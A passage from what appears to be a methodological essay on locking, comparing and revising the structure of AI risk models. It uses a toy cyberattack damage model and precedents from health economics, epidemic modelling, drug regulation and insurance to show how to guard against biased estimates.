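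Placeholder numbers should be obviously artificial. If the modeller uses careful guesses instead, the trial previews the result, and the modeller should record the total in the log.

Outside critics should see the structure and the artificial trials before they see any realistic total. Otherwise they too may find more faults in an estimate they dislike. Asking for their objections at this stage also limits what they can demand later. Lee and colleagues expected Registered Modeling Reports to stop reviewers from arguing for extra models once the data had been collected. A critic who could have objected to the toy model's leak but didn't will find it harder to object after seeing the $9.8 million estimate.

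### When the modeller can guess the answer

For a risk model, "before the result is known" can in practice mean before anyone who can change the structure has seen an estimate from the panel. An outsider can check this from dated files, unlike what a modeller privately expected.

Private expectations do matter, though. Reporting the lowest of five finished totals understates the typical one by 0.58 orders of magnitude on average. Now suppose that the modeller has to choose before the experts answer, and picks the structure that looks lowest on the modeller's own guesses. Let r be the correlation, on a logarithmic scale, between the five guessed totals and the five totals that the experts' answers would produce. Under the same assumptions as before, the average understatement is

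r × 0.58 orders of magnitude

Locking the plan removes the bias only to the extent that the modeller's guesses are uninformative. If the guesses are worthless, r is 0 and the choice introduces no bias. If r is 0.5, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 2, and if r is 0.8, by a factor of 2.9.

Unfortunately, a modeller can predict how some structural choices will affect the estimate without knowing any of the numbers. Capping attackers at one success a year can never raise the expected damage, and adding a second attack route can never lower it. A modeller who wants a low estimate can therefore register a model with the cap and without the second route, lock it months before the first interview, and follow the plan exactly.

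No registry can prevent this. Crüwell and Evans consider fraud beyond the scope of preregistration, which they think should help researchers avoid fooling themselves. They point out that someone who has already analysed an existing dataset could write up the analysis and present it as a plan. Their template asks researchers who reuse data to state what they already know about it, which at least gives readers some context. The toy model's one-page plan has an entry for this, but a single guessed total is too little. A fuller entry could be:

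> In November 2026 the modeller calculated totals for five structures from the same guesses. The totals ranged from $3.5 million to $22.9 million. The chosen structure gave $7.9 million, the second lowest. The modeller had read two published estimates for similar attacks and seen the public benchmark scores. The company that built the AI system is paying for the work and wants to release the system.

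This doesn't remove the bias, but it prompts readers to ask why the modeller dropped the structures that gave $19.3 million and $22.9 million. The plan should include the reason.

Having different people build the structure and estimate its parameters prevents a builder from offsetting an unwelcome change in the structure with a lower probability somewhere else. But the builder can still favour a structure that produces a low risk estimate.

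Separating the builder from the people who gain from the answer is more useful than keeping the builder ignorant of the totals. A builder with no preference has no reason to pick the lowest total, and so introduces no bias on average, even after guessing all five exactly. This separation is also harder to arrange, because the company that wants to release the system usually has the budget and the technical knowledge.

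The modeller can also invite an opponent to review the plan, because someone who prefers a different conclusion will investigate mistakes that the modeller might leave alone. Palmeri describes a 1994 comparison of rival models of category learning, in which he took part, as an early "adversarial" collaboration. For a risk model, the opponent might be a researcher who has argued publicly that the system is too dangerous to release. Before locking the plan, the modeller would ask this person, "What would you want to change if the estimate came out at $3 million?" The modeller would ask someone who favours release the same question about an estimate of $30 million, then accept or reject each proposal in writing.

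Review by an opponent may not work as well as it sounds. The opponent can push the structure too far the other way, or the two sides may settle on a compromise that neither believes. A company can also choose a mild opponent. Publishing the rejected proposals and the opponent's name would let readers judge how serious the review was.

### Who keeps the record

For many AI risk models, it would be unwise to post the whole plan in a public registry, as a psychologist can. A list of the steps in an attack, with the reasons why some are difficult, may help an attacker. The modeller could instead publish the question, the unit, the period, the tolerance and the combination rules, and deposit the scenarios and steps with someone who can keep them confidential.

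The modeller can also publish a hash of the confidential part, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string, so an auditor who later sees the file can confirm that it is the original. But a hash can't show how many other plans the modeller made. A modeller could publish hashes of five plans under different names, wait for the experts' answers, and reveal only the plan that gave the lowest estimate. Whoever holds the record therefore has to know about every plan for the same decision.

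A regulator could insist on that and refuse to consider an estimate whose plan arrived late. But it might lack the staff to read the plans, and companies might be reluctant to hand over drafts that reveal weaknesses. A trusted third party, such as a university or an auditing firm, may get candid documents more easily but has no power to demand them. The ozone study used a neutral third party successfully, but nobody involved had a product to release.

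Voluntary model registration has developed slowly in health economics. A 2010 call for a registry went unanswered, and when Sampson and Wrightson renewed it, they proposed starting with volunteers and a website. The volunteers would first enter models already in the literature and give each version a permanent identifier. Journals, funders and the agencies that assess new treatments could then require registration before considering a model. Sampson and Wrightson expected resistance from manufacturers and consultancies, which may want to keep their models secret to protect intellectual property and pricing information. Zawadzki and Hay also note that many assessments remain proprietary and confidential.

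Diabetes modellers got furthest in registering their models. Two groups met at Mount Hood in Oregon in 2000 to run the same simulations and compare the results, and by 2018 the meetings had grown to 13 teams and 70 participants. The network then set up a registry. *The Challenge of Transparency and Validation in Health Economic Decision Modelling* (Kent, Becker and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that held only non-technical descriptions of each model, with links to technical descriptions and published reports. Modellers could choose whether to share their code. Kent and colleagues also thought it less feasible to register every analysis plan in advance for models than for clinical trials. The registry therefore records which models exist, but a reader could not use it to show that a model's structure was set before its result was known.

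Two of the network's ideas would still transfer well. Teams would agree to run certain validation tests before they knew how their models would perform, which makes it harder to report only the successes. They would also run a set of standard simulations on each model and register any structural change that altered the results. The toy model's placeholder trials could serve as its standard simulations. When every step succeeds half the time, the model gives $14.4 million. If a later version of the code gives $11 million for the same trial, somebody has changed more than the experts' numbers.

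The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has some of what a compulsory system would need. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art methods, write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They must also write a safety framework that states the level of risk they will accept, and send it to the EU's AI Office with a report on each model that includes the results. But the code lets developers choose the structure of the risk model and give qualitative estimates. It does not require them to fix the structure before they estimate anything, or to submit the versions they abandoned.

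No team appears to have registered the structure of a published AI risk model before questioning its experts. Murray and colleagues come closest, as they hope to preregister predictions about uplift studies, but that would leave the choice of structure unregistered. It would be easiest to start with an existing model. SaferAI has published the structure of its nine cyber models, so a team applying one of them to a newer AI system could lock that model's structure, with any changes and the reasons for them, before inviting the first expert.

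## Registering several structures instead of one

A modeller can choose a structure honestly, register it and follow it exactly, and the structure can still be wrong. It might, for instance, treat attackers who differ in skill as identical. Varying the parameters won't reveal this mistake. *This Is What We Don't Know* explains that assessors cannot represent doubt about a Bayesian network's structure inside that network, so they have to build other networks alongside it.

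A modeller can therefore register a set of defensible structures in the plan and commit to reporting the result of every one. Methods for doing this differ in who proposes the structures and whether anyone combines the results.

### Running every combination

To build a specification curve, a statistician lists the choices that a reasonable person could have made differently, removes invalid options, and runs every remaining combination. A chart then shows the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one for the choices that produced it.

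Three of the toy model's structural choices have two options each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 structures. Without the leak, they give these results:

| Expected damage per year | Attackers differ in skill? | Second route? | Defenders block the method after one success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 million | No | No | Yes |
| $4.3 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| $4.9 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $5.0 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
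| $6.0 million | No | No | No |
| $9.9 million | No | Yes | No |
| $19.3 million | Yes | No | No |
| $22.9 million | Yes | Yes | No |

The estimate exceeds the $10 million tolerance only if attackers differ in skill and defenders fail to block the method, so anyone who disputes the result knows which two assumptions to investigate. Six of the eight estimates are within the tolerance, but this doesn't mean the risk has a 75% chance of being tolerable. Blocking appears in half the rows only because the modeller gave that choice two options.

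In published research, too, a single choice can account for most of the disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. On trading volume, 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed an earlier study and could confirm all of that study's hypotheses only when one time period was set to 45 days.

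Gao and Xiao also had AI agents build specification curves for ten published papers. One agent listed the choices, a second rejected invalid options before anything was estimated, a third ran the rest and a fourth checked the work. For one paper, every valid specification gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% were statistically significant. For three papers, the second agent rejected the paper's own main choice. A risk modeller should likewise screen the options before seeing any estimates.

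AI safety research already has a preregistered example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested whether scaffolds, the software that wraps a language model in extra steps, change its scores on safety benchmarks. A scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered the scores in all 18 specifications of the primary specification curve. Another scaffold, which has the model criticise its own first answer, lowered safety by 0.8 percentage points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the 384 specifications in a second, exploratory curve showed a significant improvement. A researcher who ran only one analysis of this second scaffold could have reported either a decline or an improvement.

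The plan listed 29 analytic choices and called for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. Gringras ran far fewer and logged the change as a deviation. A risk modeller can avoid this problem by listing each structure, since a list of choices doesn't specify which combinations to run.

### Weighting the results

A decision may require a single figure. Model averaging produces one by giving each structure a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If Rᵢ is the estimate from structure i and wᵢ is its weight, the combined estimate is

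R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, explain how to learn the weights from data. In the Bayesian version,

wᵢ = πᵢLᵢ / (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)

Here πᵢ is the probability someone assigned to structure i before seeing the data, and Lᵢ is the probability of the data if structure i is right.

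Suppose the plan registers three of the toy model's structures: the original ($6 million), the one with a second route ($9.9 million) and the one in which attackers differ in skill ($19.3 million). All three start with equal weights, so the average is about $11.7 million. A year then passes without a successful attack. The chance of such a year is 30% under the original structure, 13% with a second route and 1.4% if attackers differ in skill. The weights become 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03, and the average falls to $7.6 million.

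One quiet year is informative here because the model predicts at least one success in most years. It would be almost uninformative for a catastrophe. If the yearly chance is one in 1,000 under one structure and one in 10,000 under another, the probability of a quiet year is 99.9% under the first and 99.99% under the second, so the weights barely change. Before a company releases the AI system, there are no data, so the L terms are equal and cancel out. This leaves wᵢ = πᵢ, and the weights come "purely from prior beliefs", as Jackson, Thompson and Sharples put it.

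Those beliefs can decide the result:

| Weight on original structure | Weight on second route | Weight on differing skill | Average | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $11.7 million | No |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $8.5 million | Yes |

A modeller could defend either set of weights, so the plan has to fix them before anyone sees the three totals. It can also require the report to include the weights at which the decision would change. If the other two structures keep their two-to-one ratio, the average reaches $10 million when the weight on differing skill is about 23%.

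Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because the average still depends on which structures are in the set. The initial three structures average $11.7 million. Adding the structure in which defenders block the method lowers the average to $9.7 million, and also adding the one with both a second route and differing skill raises it to $12.3 million. Adding two near-copies of the original structure to the initial three instead would lower the average to $9.4 million. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples relay the advice to choose plausible models that make different predictions, because averaging several that agree achieves little.

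Even good data don't fully settle the weights. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples compared two operations for a swollen aorta, using eight model structures and data from a trial of about 1,000 patients. Under the original model, the newer operation had a 1.1% chance of being worth its cost. Weighting the structures with a rule that favours models likely to predict well raised this to 6.9%, and a rule that penalises complexity more heavily raised it to 35%. Where data exist, the plan therefore also has to specify the weighting rule.

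An average can also hide what people believe. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, discusses an Italian earthquake model built from eleven submitted models. Their estimates ranged from about 3 to 17 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 a year, with a weighted average of about 5.7. The two models experts rated highest gave about 4.75 and 6.1. An expert who thinks one of those two is right does not believe the number is 5.4, their midpoint. Zanetti also objects that experts who lack the evidence for a precise estimate can hardly assign precise weights. For someone unsure which structure is right, the average is still the correct expected damage, but the report should print the separate totals beside it.

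### Asking independent teams

A specification curve contains only the structures that its builder thought of. Independent teams may think of others.

In spring 2020, American officials had to decide when to let non-essential workplaces reopen during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) put the question to 16 research groups, which contributed 17 models. Each group received the same data on a typical county of 100,000 people and predicted outcomes over six months under four policies: stay closed, reopen when new cases fell to 5% of their peak, reopen two weeks after the peak, or reopen at once. The groups then saw one another's anonymised results, discussed them with a facilitator and ran their models again. The organisers weighted every group equally, so the group with two models had its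 weight split between them. The same rule would stop a risk modeller from gaining weight by adding near-copies of a model.

In the combined results, keeping workplaces closed reduced median infections by 82%, from 48,100 with immediate reopening to 8,527. The models' numbers differed widely, but their rankings of the policies were mostly the same. A single model's uncertainty was typically less than half that of the combined result. Shea and colleagues later found 84 similar counties that had stayed closed. These counties had a median of 48 deaths, while the prediction was 73, with a middle range of 12 to 228. The prediction was too high but reasonable, given how little anyone knew in mid-2020.

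The discussion also exposed misunderstandings. Staying closed for the whole period meant 184 days of closure by definition, but the groups' first answers varied because they had counted from different dates. A plan for several AI risk teams could include a question like this, with a known answer, to check that everyone is modelling the same thing. The organisers also changed one policy between rounds because it had let workplaces reopen at 1% of the peak, a level several models never reached. The correction was sensible, but a risk model's plan should require the teams to publish both rounds so that readers can see the effect of any such change.

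Shea and colleagues compared the models' structures and assumptions but found no obvious explanation for the differences in their results. The ASSURANCE project had similar trouble separating structure from parameters. A specification curve makes such differences easier to trace because it can change one choice at a time. A good compromise is to ask outside teams for structures and then run a specification curve over their main choices.

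### Agreeing on what to do

The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came close to a consensus that the field will need several models. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons. Different decisions call for different models, and modellers can compare models that rest on different assumptions. If the models agree, readers can be more confident in the estimate, and if they disagree, the modellers learn which assumptions matter most.

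Jackson and colleagues add that agreement on a decision may matter more than an accurate total. Models can disagree about the yearly damage and still agree that measure A is better than B, and B better than C. The toy model's three structures agree in this way about two possible measures:

| Measure | Original structure | Second route | Differing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 million | $9.9 million | $19.3 million |
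| A quarter fewer attempts | $4.5 million | $7.4 million | $14.5 million |
| Half the chance of success at step 4 | $3.0 million | $6.9 million | $9.6 million |

All three favour the measure at step 4, which also brings every estimate within the tolerance, so the company could adopt it without settling the weights. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) used Robust Decision Making, a method based on this idea, to test 78 reopening strategies under a wide range of assumptions.

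Even when the models agree on the best measure, the company needs an estimate of total risk to decide whether it may release the system without a measure. Jackson and colleagues leave open how to combine the models' totals when they differ. They point to weather forecasting, where modellers weight each model by the accuracy of its past predictions, but AI risk models have no such record.

### What a set of structures costs

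Each structure may need its own expert answers, but the extra work is moderate if the structures share most of their steps. Experts could estimate the largest version of the toy model, with separate probabilities for skilled and unskilled attackers, and the modeller could average these for the simpler versions. This would require 13 numbers instead of seven and would provide the estimates for all eight structures. Structures with different steps would need separate questions and perhaps separate panels. In the epidemic project, the median group spent 64 hours and the final results took about two months.

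AI agents may reduce the cost of building and running the structures. Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. But the agents tried a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, mostly because they copied the reports. Agreement that comes from copying adds no evidence, so teams should record their structures before they see anyone else's.

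Even structures developed separately can share an error. All eight versions of the toy model assume that a success does $5 million of damage. If the true figure is $20 million, all eight estimates are too low by a factor of four. The models can also all point to the wrong safeguard, because none of them includes the benefit of closing a route that they all leave out.

The remaining cost is a range too wide to guide the decision. The eight estimates run from $3.5 million to $22.9 million, and a company and its critics could each quote the end they prefer. A rule that every structure must be within the tolerance would be cautious, but it would let anyone block a release by getting one alarming structure into the set. The median of the three registered structures is $9.9 million, which passes, while their equal-weight average fails. So the plan also has to say which summary counts:

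> The modeller will report the totals for three structures: the original, one with a second route, and one in which attackers differ in skill. Each has a weight of one-third. The company may release the system without further safeguards only if the weighted average is below $10 million.

An opponent who reviews this plan before it is locked can propose adding a fourth structure, which may be easier to agree on than changing the structure in a plan that has only one.

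### When one structure is enough

Nuclear engineers usually choose one model. According to guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, weighting several alternative models is possible but "not typical", with earthquake hazards among the exceptions. An analyst can ignore the alternatives if there is a "consensus model", but no AI risk model has that status yet. A consensus model has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used for the purpose in question.

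When there is no consensus model, the NRC's guidance is to check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. A risk modeller can do this with rough guesses while still exploring, as long as the totals go in the log. All eight of the toy model's structures would pass if the tolerance were $30 million and fail if it were $3 million, so in either case the modeller could register one structure and attach the table of eight as a check. With a tolerance of $10 million, the decision depends on whether attackers are identical or differ in skill, so the modeller needs to register at least two structures, one for each assumption. When there is no money to run the alternatives, *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* recommends at least documenting the chosen structure, its limitations and the rival views.

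## Changing the structure when new evidence about AI arrives

Registering several structures guards against mistakes that were foreseeable before the lock, but not against later changes. AI systems gain new abilities within months, and answering the questions for a single risk model can take an expert a month of part-time work. Attackers and defenders also change their methods from month to month, so Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack chain can describe even a single year. The main drawback of fixing a structure is that the resulting estimate may be out of date, however carefully it is documented.

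One remedy is to build change into the structure, for example by including defenders who respond to each attack. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible, but it adds many parameters that experts would struggle to estimate. The alternative is to keep the structure simple and revise it often. Touzet and colleagues want modellers to update their models repeatedly as test results and incident reports come in. However, participants at the 2026 workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that the field has too few people to keep up. Frequent revision also gives modellers back some of the freedom that locking the structure removed, so a plan has to specify which changes they can make without permission and which they must justify.

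### A new score, a worn-out benchmark and an unknown route

A new evaluation score is the easiest evidence to incorporate because it changes only a parameter's value, using a rule already in the plan. SaferAI's experts have estimated most parameters at several levels of AI ability, and a system reaches a level when it solves that level's benchmark task more than nine times out of ten. Murray and colleagues intend modellers to interpolate between these levels, so that anyone can turn a later system's score into a probability without consulting the experts again. Suppose the experts gave the toy model's fourth step a probability of 0.3 for a system that can solve the third task, and 0.4 for one that can also solve the fourth. When a new system solves the fourth task, the model's estimate rises from $6 million to $8 million.

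The experts' answers go out of date, however. They describe the defences that existed at the time, and they are a poor guide to a system that can solve every task on the list. The baseline is also a problem. Jackson and colleagues expect that good data on attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers adopt it, and that modellers may have to recruit volunteers and measure the difference AI makes in uplift studies. They suggest comparing the results with the model's estimates before adding them to the model, since results already used as inputs can no longer test it.

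Modellers can foresee some changes without knowing when they will come. For example, a benchmark stops distinguishing between the systems that matter when they all score close to 0% or all score close to 100%. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in March 2026, the leading AI systems scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but a cybersecurity benchmark could stop being informative just as fast.

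On the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, the same system scored only 70.3%. A modeller who relied on the adapted setup would have to replace the benchmark, while one who relied on the standard setup could keep it. The rule for replacing a benchmark therefore has to name the setup:

> If any AI system scores above 90% on the benchmark's standard setup, the modeller will switch to the next benchmark listed in this plan. The experts will estimate the affected steps once with each benchmark, for the same AI system.

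The overlap shows how much of a change in the estimate comes from the benchmark rather than from AI. Murray and colleagues tried something similar with language models as simulated experts. For AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, the two benchmarks led to estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Even differences this small compound when a model multiplies its steps together. If a new benchmark raised all four of the toy model's steps by 3.6 points, the estimate would rise from $6 million to $8.4 million even though AI had not changed.

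If a system completes every task on the list, the modeller should present the estimate as a lower bound, because a perfect score shows only that the system is capable enough to do the hardest task.

Nobody can write a rule for everything. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) mentions a 50-page economics paper with a 159-page registered plan. Over the next eight years, researchers registered ten more plans for follow-up work, totaling 368 pages.

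The remaining changes are surprises, such as a route to harm that nobody had modelled. Experts have suggested to Murray and colleagues that an AI agent, rather than a person, might attack a new kind of target, such as self-driving cars, with a computer worm that uses AI. A model that begins by counting criminals has no place for this. The modeller could force it in by raising the number of attackers, but the steps, the speed and the damage would all be wrong. The model needs a structural revision, and for that the plan can fix only the procedure:

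1. Name the events that will trigger a review.
2. When one occurs, write down any change to the structure and the reason for it, with the date, before calculating the new total.
3. Question the experts about the new parts only, unless their old answers are out of date.
4. Run the old and new structures on the same values.
5. Report both totals, and state which one the decision uses.

### Triggers that an outsider can check

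The workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model. Participants did generally agree that important new evidence should prompt an update, and that a calendar alone should not. With only a calendar, modellers would react too slowly when AI changes fast and waste effort when little has happened. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers. All of them need sharper wording before a plan can use them:

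| Proposed trigger | A version that an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| A significantly more capable AI system | A system reliably solves a benchmark task that no earlier system could |
| A novel attack campaign | A government security agency describes an attack that does not fit the model's steps |
| A new capability evaluation | An uplift study puts a step's probability outside the experts' pooled range |
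| A failed core assumption | Two reviewers agree in writing that an assumption listed in the plan is now false |

A trigger requires a review whatever the current total is, so modellers no longer look for mistakes only when they dislike the result. Reviewers may conclude that nothing needs to change, and they should record that in the log too.

The last trigger in the table requires a list of assumptions. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and how confident the modeller is. Someone can check the list against incident databases, reports on attackers' methods, and logs of how people use AI systems. Only the developers hold those logs, so an outside modeller may not find out that an assumption has failed.

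Some triggers should be able to lower the estimate. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and yearly figures show no increase, Murray and colleagues think the model needs a review. One of their own models makes a prediction specific enough to use as a trigger. It predicts that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each group in one class of attackers will carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, in which criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice. However, it is hard to attribute a rise, or its absence, to any particular level of AI ability because AI's abilities and the number of attacks are changing at the same time. If the rise doesn't appear, that is a good reason to re-examine the model, but it is weak evidence about which part is wrong.

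If the review leads to a structural revision, the modeller should use the dated note to describe the evidence, the change, and which way they expect the estimate to move. They should also say whether they would make the same change if it moved the estimate the other way. The note makes it harder to try several revisions and then find a reason for the most convenient one. It can't prove that the modeller was unbiased, because anyone can predict, without running the model, that adding a route will raise the total.

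### The old and new versions side by side

Suppose that two things happen to the toy model after the lock. A new AI system scores higher on the chosen benchmarks, which raises the four steps' probabilities to 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Then an incident report reveals a second route, independent of the first, that works in 5% of attempts. Leaving out the 1% leak for now, the chance that an attempt succeeds is:

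- old structure, old values: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03
- old structure, new values: 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.084
- new structure, old values: 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.0785
- new structure, new values: 1 − 0.916 × 0.95 = 0.1298

With 40 attempts a year and $5 million of damage per success, these become:

| Expected damage per year | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Old structure | $6.0 million | $16.8 million |
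| New structure | $15.7 million | $26.0 million |

The estimate has risen by $20.0 million. If the modeller updates the parameter values first, $10.8 million of the rise comes from the parameters and $9.2 million from the structure. If the modeller adds the route first, $10.3 million comes from the parameters and $9.7 million from the structure.

The shares shift because the second route makes a difference only in attempts where the first one fails. If p is the chance that the first route works, the second adds

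0.05 × (1 − p) × $200 million = $10 million × (1 − p)

The new route adds $9.7 million with the old values, where p is 0.03, but only $9.2 million with the new values, where p is 0.084, because more attempts would have succeeded anyway. Neither order of making the changes is more correct, so the modeller can report both results or average them, which gives about $10.5 million for the parameters and $9.4 million for the structure.

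The order in which the modeller adds changes hardly matters here, but it can matter a great deal. In the earlier comparison of structures, letting attackers differ in skill and letting defenders block the method after one success together lower the original estimate from $6.0 million to $4.9 million. Skill appears to raise the estimate by $13.3 million if the modeller adds it first, but by only $1.4 million if the modeller adds blocking first. Someone who wanted to play down the importance of skill could choose to add blocking first, so a report that divides a change in the estimate among its causes has to give the results for every order or say which order the plan specified.

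The table also shows whether the revision affects the decision. In the example with the second route, either the new scores or the new route alone raises the estimate above the $10 million tolerance. The company can't release the system under either structure, so it doesn't have to settle the argument about the route first.

The case would be different if the modeller responded to the $16.8 million estimate by adding defenders who block the method. The estimate would fall to $4.85 million, and the release would depend entirely on the revision. A reviewer should then ask when defenders began blocking the method. If they started last month, the revision reflects new evidence, but if they started before the lock, the modeller has to explain why the plan left this out and why the omission was noticed only after the total rose.

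Other differences between versions of the model can be mistaken for the effect of new evidence. Two panels can answer the same question very differently, so a new panel should also estimate the parameters for the old AI system. Experts who have read the incident report may raise the first step's probability to allow for the new route, which would count that route twice in the model. The question should therefore cover only the original route.

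The modeller also has to decide whether to keep the leak, which allowed 1% for all unmodelled routes together. A single one of those routes has turned out to work in 5% of attempts, which suggests that the leak was too small. This is a reason to keep it, although a modeller might argue that it has served its purpose and can be removed. With the leak kept at 1%, the new total is $27.7 million.

### How medicine and insurance control changes

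Drug regulators face a similar problem with adaptive trials, in which researchers look at the results partway through and may then drop a dose or recruit more patients. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline that the US drug regulator has published for comment, defines a trial as adaptive only if its protocol described the possible changes before the trial began. Researchers have to say when they will look, what may change and which rule they expect to follow, and they should keep the number of changes small. The requirements are strict because researchers who adjust the number of patients according to the effect seen so far, and then use an ordinary analysis, can more than double the chance of a false positive.

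The draft also emphasizes keeping interim results confidential, often with the help of an independent committee. A risk modelling project could do the same by having a reviewer keep the current total hidden from the modeller while the modeller revises the structure.

The guideline does not cover unplanned changes, or changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. This limits the comparison, because most evidence about AI comes from outside the risk model. The guideline is a good precedent for replacing a benchmark that is no longer useful, but it is little help with the newly discovered route.

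Makers of medical devices that use AI want to keep improving the software after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a maker describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying again each time. A risk modeller could similarly ask reviewers to approve a list of replacement benchmarks. This approach works only for changes that someone has anticipated.

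Insurance regulation is the closest precedent for changing a model when unexpected evidence arrives. Insurers in the European Union have to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year, and they may calculate the amount with their own model if the supervisor approves the model. Under Article 115 of the Solvency II directive (2009), the supervisor also approves a policy for changing the model, which has to distinguish major changes from minor ones. Insurers need approval before they make a major change to the model or any change to the policy. Minor changes that follow the policy don't need approval.

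This is a useful precedent because an insurer profits from a low figure, just as an AI company does if it wants to release a system. It also allows for changes that nobody foresaw, by sending the major ones to someone who does not share the profit. The obvious way round such a rule is to split a major change into several minor ones. Five revisions that each lower the toy model's estimate by 10% would take it from $16.8 million to $9.9 million, just inside the tolerance. A plan that borrows the distinction should therefore measure the combined effect of all changes since the last approval:

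> A change is major if it alters the structure, or if all changes since the last approval together move the estimate by more than 10% or across the tolerance. Changes that only enter new scores under the plan's rules do not count. Two outside reviewers must approve a major change before the company relies on it for a release.

### Analyses added after a plan

Economists have asked how far readers can trust an analysis that researchers add after seeing their data. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarfati and Vilfort, 83% of experimental economists accepted departures from a registered plan if the researchers disclosed them, but they disagreed widely about how large those departures could be.

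According to Sarfati and Vilfort, even honest researchers can report misleading results. Suppose a researcher reports an extra result only when the planned result is large. If the two results are correlated, the extra one will also tend to be too large when it is reported. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not correct for this, so it will contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

Their solution is to define a "deviation set", meaning all the possible results that would have led the researcher to add the analysis. They then calculate an interval that is right 95% of the time within that set:

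P(the interval contains the true value | the results fall in the deviation set) = 95%

The correction grows when the planned and added results are strongly correlated and when the actual results lie close to the edge of the set. It disappears if the planned and added results are independent.

They apply the method to an experiment on sleep among workers in Chennai, India. The researchers had planned to analyse two night-sleep treatments separately, but combined them after seeing the results. The ordinary interval for the effect of naps in the combined analysis ran from 0.031 to 0.182. One stated reason for combining the treatments was that workers who received naps plus a night treatment did about as well as those who received only naps. Correcting the interval for this reason alone did not change it. Another reason was that neither night treatment had a significant effect by itself. Correcting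 for both reasons gave an interval from −0.0001 to 0.184, which just includes zero.

No correction is necessary if the researchers would have added the analysis regardless of the results. This can be true when they fix an honest mistake in the plan, respond to an event such as a pandemic, or learn something new about the setting. In one study of government purchasing, the researchers learned from conversations with participants that the type of supervisor mattered, so they added an analysis of supervisor type.

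The formula cannot be applied to a risk model because it requires knowing how the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment, and how strongly the planned and added results are correlated. A panel's opinions about a future attack provide neither. A reviewer can still ask whether the modeller would have made the same change after a different total. A note dated before the modeller knew any total would be strong evidence that they would have, and one dated before the new total is weaker but still useful.

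A real discovery can still fail this test. Suppose the modeller searches for evidence about defenders only because the estimate came out at $16.8 million, and finds a genuine report that they block repeated attacks. The report's content does not depend on the estimate, but the modeller would not have looked for it if the estimate had been $6 million. Triggers fixed in advance deal with this better than any explanation written later. Sarfati and Vilfort also prove that no useful correction method can guarantee valid results if researchers are free to state any reason they like.

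### Whether warnings should face a lower bar

There is a good case for accepting revisions that raise the risk estimate on weaker evidence than revisions that lower it. Wrongly raising the estimate may delay a useful product, while wrongly lowering it may lead to irreversible harm. Companies that pay for risk models usually prefer lower estimates, so a stricter test for lowering them would offset some of that pressure. Most models also leave out some routes to harm. Finding one new route can be enough to show that the risk is too high, but showing that the risk is acceptable requires some confidence about every other route.

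The argument against testing decreases more strictly than increases is that it distorts the estimate. Suppose honest revisions are equally likely to multiply the estimate by 1.5 or divide it by 1.5, and reviewers accept every increase but only half of the decreases. After ten proposals, the estimate would typically be about 2.8 times as high, even if the real risk had stayed the same. Decision-makers who noticed the drift would start to discount the estimate, even when it was right. Opponents of a release could also exploit the lower bar for increases by repeatedly proposing alarming revisions.

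The better solution is for reviewers to apply the same standard of evidence to increases and decreases, so that the estimate stays as accurate as they can make it. Any extra caution belongs in the tolerance and in the rule for what happens during a review, where everyone can see it. For instance, the company could act on the higher of the two totals until the reviewers decide. In the example with defenders who block the method, it would act on $16.8 million rather than $4.85 million. To stop opponents from using this rule to block a release indefinitely, the plan could require one of its triggers to have occurred and give the reviewers 30 days to decide.

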